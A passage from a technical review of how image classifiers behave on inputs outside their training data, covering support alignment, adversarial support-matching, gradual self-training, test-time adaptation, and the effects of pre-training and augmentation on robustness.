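With α = 2, domain-adversarial training classified only 0.9% of its worst class correctly, compared with 68.4% for support alignment. But support alignment loses some accuracy when the class frequencies match. On VisDA-2017, a larger set of object images, it reached 64.8% with balanced classes, against 75.4% for domain-adversarial training. With α = 2, support alignment reached 52.5%, a network without adaptation 45.3%, and domain-adversarial training 43.1%.

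Support alignment can still match a deployment class to the wrong training class. In the examples of Zhao and Johansson, the bad solutions match the distributions perfectly, so they also match the supports. The method also assumes that each deployment class has a counterpart in training. If a classifier is trained only on healthy and pneumonic lungs and tuberculosis appears in deployment, matching would push the tuberculosis images towards one of the known classes.

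### Missing combinations of class and subgroup

*Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) studies a more specific gap, in which every class occurs in training but not in every subgroup. In the main example, a classifier must tell the digit 2 from the digit 4. The training data contain purple 2s, green 2s and green 4s, but no purple 4s, so the network can learn to label anything purple a 2, regardless of its shape.

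Removing colour from the features using only the training data does not work well. In those data, the digit carries information about colour, because a 4 is never purple. Features that contain no information about colour would therefore contain little about the digit either.

Kehrenberg and colleagues instead use unlabelled deployment data that contain all four combinations:

1. Cluster the deployment images into four groups, and draw small sets of images, called bags, with equal numbers from each group.
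2. Draw training bags with equal numbers of 2s and 4s, and fill the place of each missing purple 4 with a green 4.
3. Train a discriminator to tell whether a whole bag came from training or deployment.
4. Train the feature extractor to fool the discriminator while keeping the digit predictable. A separate code stores the colour, so that a decoder can still reconstruct the image.

A deployment bag might then contain a purple 2, a green 2, a purple 4 and a green 4, and a training bag might contain a purple 2, a green 2 and two green 4s. The bags contain the same digits and differ only in colour, so the extractor can make them indistinguishable by discarding colour. If the training bag had a second purple 2 instead of the second green 4, the bags would contain the same colours but different digits, and the extractor would learn to discard the digit.

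The clusters were right for 96% of images on average. Over 30 runs, accuracy on the worse of the two colours stayed around 95% or higher, while standard classifiers did no better than chance on purple digits. Without clustering, the method still usually beat the standard classifiers, but it did worse than them in one run.

Removing purple 2s from training as well made the results much less reliable. The median accuracy remained high, but some runs did worse than ordinary training. The images can now be divided in two ways that fit the training labels. One separates 2s from 4s, and the other groups green 2s with purple 4s and green 4s with purple 2s. Success therefore depends on the network being biased towards the first, simpler division.

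Real photographs were harder to cluster. The task was to detect smiles in celebrity photographs, and the researchers removed one combination of gender and expression at a time. Clustering was only about 60% accurate on the missing combination and often gave worse results than drawing bags at random. The random bags were already fairly well balanced because the four combinations were similarly common. Some version of the method still matched or beat the baselines that had no extra labels.

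Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Attribute Bias with Adversarial Support-Matching*, extended the test to 60 kinds of object in 6 settings, such as grass or water. They excluded from training every combination with fewer than 75 images. Overall accuracy was similar for all methods, but theirs did best on the combinations with the lowest accuracy, even with unbalanced bags. When the discriminator judged single images instead of bags, the method failed in most of the five runs.

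The method depends on knowing how many combinations exist and on having all of them in the deployment data. When the subgroups are groups of people, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest getting the number from census data. They also warn that a clustering algorithm may overlook a small subgroup and split a large one instead.

### Self-training through intermediate data

Self-training takes a different approach. A classifier labels new inputs, and a new classifier then trains on these pseudo-labels. Gradual self-training repeats this along a chain of data sets that lead from the training distribution to the deployment distribution. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes each step as

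h_t = the classifier f with the lowest total loss ℓ(f(x), h_{t−1}(x)) over the unlabelled inputs of step t

Suppose class 0 starts between −2 and −1 on a line and class 1 between 1 and 2, with a threshold at 0. Both classes move right by 0.8 at every step. After six steps, class 0 lies between 2.8 and 3.8 and class 1 between 5.8 and 6.8, both outside the training support. The original threshold labels everything 1, and self-training on the final inputs alone cannot correct this because every pseudo-label is 1.

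Retraining on the intermediate inputs lets the threshold move with the classes. After one step, class 0 lies between −1.2 and −0.2 and class 1 between 1.8 and 2.8, so the old threshold still gives correct pseudo-labels. Retraining on these labels moves the threshold to 0.8, the middle of the new gap, so it also labels the next step's inputs correctly. After six steps the threshold is at 4.8, and every label is correct.

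The threshold moves only if training favours a wide margin. A threshold left at 0 also fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly, but it would start making mistakes at the second step. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, therefore find regularisation essential even with unlimited data. Their guarantee assumes that class frequencies stay constant, that a linear classifier can separate the classes well at every step, and that no point of either class moves further than the margin in one step. If α₀ is the initial loss and r is the step size divided by the margin, then with unlimited unlabelled data the loss after T steps is at most

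(2/(1 − r))^(T+1) × α₀

When steps are half as long as the margin, the bound quadruples with each additional step. An initial loss of 0.1% gives bounds of 1.6%, 6.4% and 25.6% after one, two and three steps. Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which the loss itself grows exponentially, because each classifier learns the previous one's mistakes and adds new ones. If the initial loss is zero and the classes remain separable, the loss stays at zero.

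Tests of the method used digits rotated by up to 60° and American high-school portraits, which were classified by gender. The labelled portraits date from 1905 to 1935, and the deployment portraits from 1969 to 1973.

| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on deployment inputs only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled inputs at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
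| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

In a separate comparison, turning off regularisation reduced accuracy on rotated digits from 83.8% to 45.8%. Using the classifier's probabilities as pseudo-labels, instead of its single best label, reduced it to 44.1%. A classifier already reproduces its own probabilities, so training on them changes it little.

The kind of intermediate data also matters. Kumar and colleagues replaced the intermediate angles with mixtures of upright and fully rotated digits, raising the share of rotated ones by five percentage points at each step. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as with no intermediate data. Although the mixture changed gradually, there was still a gap of about 55° between the upright and rotated digits. Similarly, photographs taken at dusk could help a classifier trained on daytime photographs adapt to night, but slowly increasing the share of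 night photographs probably would not.

### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation updates a trained classifier on each batch of deployment inputs as it arrives, without access to the training data. The simplest version changes only batch normalisation, which subtracts an average from each feature and divides the result by a standard deviation. This version replaces the averages and standard deviations stored during training with those of the current batch. TENT also does this, and adjusts a scale and an offset for each feature to reduce the entropy of the predictions, which makes them more confident. EATA adds filters that select which inputs are used for these adjustments.

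Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested the three methods on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. TENT raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average, EATA by 12.3, and new batch statistics alone by 12.2, so most of the benefit came from the new statistics. The largest gains were on noisy images. Under the most damaging noise, accuracy was 27% without adaptation and 67% with TENT.

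Each method reduced accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the original network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, and the largest reported for TENT was 1.1 points.

Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that EATA did little more than update the statistics because its filters were too strict. One filter rejected any prediction whose cosine similarity to the average of earlier predictions exceeded 0.05. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, even a fully confident prediction has a similarity to it of about 0.32. The filter probably rejected almost every image after the first batch, so this result is weak evidence about filtering in general.

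Replacing the statistics is a crude way of matching feature distributions, and it has the same weakness when class frequencies change. Suppose one feature is −1 for dogs and 1 for cats, and the boundary is at 0. Subtracting the batch average changes nothing in a balanced batch, where the average is 0. In a batch of only cats, the average is 1, so subtracting it puts every cat exactly on the boundary.

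Minimising entropy adds a different risk, because it strengthens the label the classifier already predicts. With two classes, entropy falls at a rate of g × p × (1 − p) as the gap g between the logits widens, where p is the classifier's confidence. This rate is never negative, so on any single input the method pushes towards the current label, whether it is right or wrong. The rate is 0.21 at a gap of 2 but only 0.015 at a gap of 6, so a moderately confident error quickly becomes a very confident one, which then barely changes. The adjustments also apply to all later inputs, so a mistake on one night photograph can spread to similar ones.

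In the extreme case, the classifier gives every input the same label with full confidence, so its predictions have zero entropy. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies two shortcuts to low entropy: enlarging all the logits and pushing every input towards one dominant class. It finds that weaker networks are at greater risk because their initial predictions are less reliable. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, traces the failure to the shift, which can merge the clusters of different classes before adaptation begins. Minimising entropy then reinforces the wrong groups.

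A common remedy is to adapt only on inputs whose predictions have low entropy. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) combines this filter with a search for weights at which small changes barely affect the entropy. But an entropy filter cannot remove confident errors. For example, EATA's entropy limit for ten classes is about 0.92. A wrong prediction with 90% confidence, and the rest spread evenly over the other nine classes, has an entropy of about 0.54 and passes the filter.

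Guha Majumdar and Saha ran the methods for 256 batches of severely corrupted images without resetting the network, and none collapsed. TENT's accuracy on one type of noise rose from 74.4% the first time to 76.4% when that noise returned. However, the original network was right on 56% of the most severely corrupted images, and all the images showed known classes. If a network starts out mostly wrong in a region missing from the training data, entropy can fall just as steadily while the errors become more confident. An operator without labels could not tell the two cases apart from the entropy curve.

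## How pre-training affects behaviour outside the training support

Where the training data leave labels undetermined, a neural network's answers depend partly on the weights it had before training. Many developers now start from pre-trained weights instead of random ones. Pre-training fits a network to a large general collection, such as ImageNet or hundreds of millions of captioned web images. Fine-tuning then trains the network on examples of the task. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while linear probing changes only the final layer. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, can also classify photographs without fine-tuning ("zero-shot") by comparing each one with a phrase like "a photo of a cat" for each class. Here, a fine-tuned classifier's training distribution means the distribution its fine-tuning examples came from.

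### Which initial weights survive training

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove, for logistic regression, exactly which part of the initial weights survives. The classifier has a weight vector w, labels y are +1 or −1, and training minimises

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

over the training examples. The proof assumes that the training inputs lie in a subspace W with fewer dimensions than the input space, and that some w attains the minimum loss. With a suitable step size, gradient descent then converges to

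ŵ = w\* + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to W)

where w\* lies in W and depends only on the training data. The gradient is a sum of multiples of training inputs, which all lie in W, so no step ever changes the perpendicular part. Inside W the loss is strictly convex and has a single minimum, so every starting point leads to the same w\*.

For example, let x₁ measure how catlike an animal's shape is and x₂ how dark the photograph is. All the training photographs were taken in daytime, so x₂ = 0. Cats appear in 75% of the photographs with x₁ = 1 and 25% of those with x₁ = −1. The loss is lowest when the first weight is log 3, or about 1.1. Training doesn't change the second weight from its initial value. The table gives the resulting probability of "cat" for two photographs with the same shape.

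| Initial second weight | Day photograph (1, 0) | Night photograph (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 75% | 29% |
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 75% | 96% |

Random initialization might set the second weight to −1, and the classifier would then label the cat photographed at night a dog. Pre-training on photographs taken in all kinds of light might instead set this weight near 0, so that the classifier applies its daytime rule at night too. These classifiers all have the same training loss, so the daytime photographs can't be used to choose between them.

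The subspace W is usually larger than the training support. In this example, a photograph at (5, 0) is outside the support, but the training data still fix its prediction because a linear rule extends along any direction in which the inputs vary. Initial weights therefore matter only in directions where the training inputs never vary. A penalty on large weights would also shrink the part of the weights perpendicular to W towards zero if training went on long enough. Deep networks have no clean division between fixed and free weights, so for them the theorem only suggests the hypothesis that pre-training should help with inputs outside the training support but not with shifts inside it.

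### Effective robustness

Pre-trained networks are usually more accurate on familiar inputs too, so a higher accuracy after a shift does not prove that they handle the shift better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues correct for this with effective robustness. They first measure many networks trained from scratch, before and after the shift. The two accuracies lie close to a straight line once Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, has transformed both. The line gives a predicted accuracy after the shift:

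predicted accuracy = Φ(a Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b)

Effective robustness is the actual accuracy minus this prediction. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, the line predicts 63% for a network with 80% held-out accuracy. A pre-trained network with 80% accuracy before the shift and 70% after it therefore has an effective robustness of 7 points. Another network with 90% before and 78% after has no effective robustness, although it is more accurate both before and after the shift.

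Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pre-trained networks, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 trained on ImageNet from scratch. The largest pre-trained network had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion captioned images. Some pre-trained networks had substantial effective robustness on sketches of ImageNet classes, but the highest value on ImageNet-V2, a later dataset that imitates the original, was 1.80 points.

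They then built four shifts, each with a known relation to the training support. One, a tint, replaced a quarter of each pixel's value with a colour.

| Shift | Training images | Deployment images | Effective robustness of pre-trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half have a colour specific to their class, half a random one | Random colours | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes supply 20% of images | The same classes supply 80% | Close to zero |
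| Unseen tint | No tint | Random colours | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

Only the last two shifts introduce new inputs, so the results match the hypothesis. These results come from a single architecture, with two pre-trained versions and up to three ways of fine-tuning each.

When 90% of the training images had the colour of their class, pre-training did help somewhat with the misleading tint. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that images with random tints were so rare that the shift was nearly out-of-support.

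### Dividing natural shifts in two

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used a domain classifier to divide three natural collections into in-support and out-of-support parts. They built it from a CLIP network, calibrated its probabilities, and converted them into an estimate of p(x)/q(x), the ImageNet density of an image divided by its density in the shifted collection. Images with a ratio below 0.2 counted as out of support. They scored each image with a classifier trained on the nine tenths of its collection that did not include it.

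| Collection | In support | Out of support |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, sculptures) | 588 | 29,412 |

On Sketch and ImageNet-R, effective robustness was substantially higher on out-of-support images than on in-support images. Part of the gap arose because the out-of-support images were harder, leaving more room for improvement. Reweighting them to match the difficulty of the in-support images narrowed the gap, but it remained large. On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was low on both groups.

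The cut-off can group uncommon inputs with absent ones. If night photographs made up 9% of a training set and half of the deployment inputs, the ratio of their training share to their deployment share would be 0.18, and they would count as out of support despite appearing in the training set.

ImageNet-V2 is the most doubtful case. The method puts 81% of it out of support, yet Cohen-Wang and colleagues find the in-support and out-of-support images hard to tell apart by eye, and *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the whole dataset as in-distribution. The domain classifier may have picked up small traces of how people collected the images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that accuracy falls on ImageNet-V2 because it contains harder examples, which pre-training would not fix. The in-support part of Sketch has only 162 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about four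 points.

### Biased training data

Even after pre-training, a classifier can lower its training loss by using a misleading feature. For example, if most cats in the training images are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, it can use the background to tell them apart. The 2026 paper *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* still treats such features as a problem for vision transformers.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on satellite images from 2002 to 2012, in which some world regions were underrepresented, and tested them on images from 2016 and 2017. They compared pre-training with retraining the final layer on data that gave each region equal weight. Each method improved effective robustness in the worst-performing region, and combining them improved it most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, which suggests that they solve different problems.

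In another experiment, classifiers predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. In the CelebA collection, 24% of women are blond but only 2% of men, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut. The researchers measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and hair colour the classifier handled worst. A CLIP network fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness. The researchers then took 32 portraits of women, made a copy of each with the hair edited to the other class, and fine-tuned the same pre-trained network on the resulting 64 images. It became accurate and robust. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but they needed many more examples to approach the same accuracy.

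The 64 images contained no men, so the training data did not cover them. The pre-trained network was more accurate on men than networks trained from scratch that were equally accurate on women. Pre-training enabled the network to extrapolate to men, and the edited pairs removed the bias. However, the full procedure used more than 64 images, because the researchers chose the training settings by averaging over 32 such sets from a pool of 16,000.

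Pre-training can also give a model a bad starting point. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe how Salman and colleagues pre-trained a network on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and found that it remained very sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them.

### What fine-tuning can undo

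Training a logistic regression does not change the component of its weights perpendicular to the training inputs. Fine-tuning a deep network also changes its features, which can worsen its behaviour in regions without fine-tuning examples. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found that networks pre-trained on larger data sets had effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lost it by the end. Cohen-Wang and colleagues still found some effective robustness on sketches after full fine-tuning, so how much remains probably depends on the shift.

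Several remedies keep the network closer to its pre-trained state. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) reports that earlier work achieved a good balance between performance on familiar and shifted inputs by averaging the original CLIP weights with the fine-tuned ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that this can help even when the fine-tuning data is biased, because the original weights never depended on that data.

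Low-rank fine-tuning keeps the original weights fixed and learns only a small correction to them. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) used it to detect manipulated images. With the same large pre-trained network, low-rank fine-tuning had a mean score of 0.770 over five test sets, compared with 0.681 for full fine-tuning.

### Newer models

Results since 2025 are broadly compatible with the hypothesis, but few isolate support shift. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a network that Meta pre-trained on unlabelled images. With only a linear classifier trained on its features, the network beat its predecessor by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions. It was nearly level with two strong rivals on ImageNet-V2. These are raw accuracies, so some of the gains may reflect a better network overall.

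Researchers disagree about which property of pre-training matters most. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* that effective robustness after fine-tuning depended mainly on the quantity of pre-training data. In *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?* (2025), vision-language models took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on shifted images. The best reached 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best self-supervised model with large-scale pre-training. The paper concludes that quantity alone does not explain the difference and that language probably contributes. The two kinds of model may also have learned from different kinds of image, which would have a similar effect.

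Pre-training helps less consistently on data other than images. *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models* (2026) tested networks pre-trained on graphs from many fields, adapting them to new data sets with one labelled example per class. The best of them clearly beat ordinary graph networks on most of the new data sets, but no single model was best on all of them.

*Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) pre-trained 88 models for tables, each on a single data set, and evaluated them on 107 others. The models did no better on data from their own subject area than on data from other areas. For tables, pre-training seems to teach models a general way of fitting data more than facts about a region of inputs.

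*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* proves guarantees for transformers that adapt to a new task from examples in their input, but only if the support of the test tasks lies inside the support of the pre-training tasks. Relying on such a guarantee therefore requires knowing which tasks the pre-training data covered.

### Regions the pre-training data may already cover

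Nobody knows in detail which inputs web-scale pre-training collections cover. A region missing from the fine-tuning data may have been common in the pre-training data, in which case good accuracy there is not evidence of extrapolation.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) measured how much CLIP's accuracy on "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art, depends on having renditions in its pre-training data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained domain classifiers on most of them. To find renditions, they used the density-ratio method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the best of the four they compared. At least 7.9% of a collection of 200 million web images (about 16 million) were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

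They then trained CLIP networks from scratch on sets of 57 million images each. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

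Most of CLIP's success on renditions therefore depended on having seen renditions. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, the network trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as one trained on an equally large random sample. Larger training sets did not close the gap. The network trained on natural images still showed some extrapolation, since 17.8% accuracy is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. Filtering errors may explain part of this accuracy, because a classifier with 98% precision could leave about a million wrongly sorted images among the 57 million.

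Removing near-copies of test images is not enough to rule out this explanation. After researchers cleaned an earlier data set this way, at least 6.4% of its images were still renditions.

Some of the networks Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested were pre-trained on LAION-2B, a huge web collection that almost certainly includes sketches, so their effective robustness on Sketch probably comes in part from coverage during pre-training. Upside-down photographs are presumably much rarer on the web, so the flip experiment is better evidence of extrapolation.

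A classifier can still fail on inputs that resemble images in its pre-training data. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned networks on some kinds of image, such as sketches and product photographs, and tested them on a kind left out of fine-tuning. The similarity between a test image and its nearest pre-training image predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment, the similarity that CLIP gave to an image and the name of its true class before fine-tuning, predicted accuracy better.

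| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Best single method (CLIPood) | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test kind | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP less accurate on the well-aligned images. Even the best method improved accuracy on poorly aligned images much less than training with labels from the test domain did. The gap was widest on wildlife-camera photographs, where CLIPood labelled 19.9% of poorly aligned images correctly, compared with 83.2% for the network trained with labels from those cameras.

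The alignment score is partly circular. Zero-shot CLIP chooses the class whose name is most similar to the image, so a high score for the true class is nearly equivalent to a correct prediction. An operator also cannot compute the score for an unlabelled input.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to remove knowledge from CLIP after pre-training. They trained it to make the features of images from DomainNet, a collection with sketches and clip art, indistinguishable from those of random noise, while continuing its normal training on other images. Its accuracy on DomainNet sketches was then 45.5%, compared with 57.2% after the normal training alone. On 33 other data sets, mean accuracy fell from 49.7% to 45.5%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also fell by three points, so the procedure caused some general damage and only approximates a network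 that never saw images like DomainNet's.

Son and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and found lower accuracy on data sets that were less like ImageNet, with a correlation of −0.76 between unfamiliarity and accuracy. But their unfamiliarity score averages a score for images and a score for class names. The image score alone had a correlation of only −0.10 with accuracy, against −0.61 for the class-name score, so the result is stronger evidence about unfamiliar classes than about unfamiliar-looking images.

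*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) avoids most of this uncertainty by searching the pre-training data and testing CLIP only on combinations of objects that never occurred there. CLIP did better when the individual objects were common in pre-training. An input missing from the pre-training data is thus easier when it combines familiar parts than when it contains a new one.

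### Augmentation and synthetic data

A developer who knows which inputs are missing can also try to add them through data augmentation, which alters training examples and keeps their labels. Darkening daytime photographs of cats, for instance, gives the classifier labelled images that the original source never produced. This relies on the labels staying correct after the change and on the altered images resembling those seen in deployment. Real night photographs often contain headlights and camera noise that darkened daytime ones lack.

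Augmentation works well when the designer knows exactly how the inputs will change. In a version of CIFAR-10 from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 80% of training images had a tint specific to their class, while deployment images had random tints and a black border. Training on randomly tinted images removed the misleading link between tint and class, and pre-training helped with the unseen border. Combining the two gave the highest accuracy in deployment. In *Control+Shift*, by contrast, general-purpose augmentation still left a drop of around ten points.

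Augmentation has a weaker record when the change is unknown. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) lists it among four families of methods for preparing a model for unseen kinds of data. The paper cites standardised tests from 2020 in which carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat prominent methods on several benchmarks.

Training on real examples from the missing region is still the most direct remedy, as shown by CLIP's gain when renditions were added to its training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that networks trained on a larger number of natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Broad pre-training can therefore reduce how many examples are needed from a missing region, even where it cannot replace them.

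Image generators can supply examples when real ones are scarce. Son and colleagues asked a language model for 512 artistic styles and generated eight images in each, 4,096 in total. They used the images, which had no class labels, to teach CLIP which features reflect style, so that training could make the features used for classification independent of the style features. The method outperformed other fine-tuning methods mainly on the data sets least like ImageNet. It also changed the training losses, so the synthetic images account for only part of the improvement.

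Synthetic images can introduce their own biases. In the hair-colour experiment, the image editor often changed skin tone and eye colour along with the hair. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to discard every change outside the hair region, because the network could otherwise have learned to predict hair colour from those changes.
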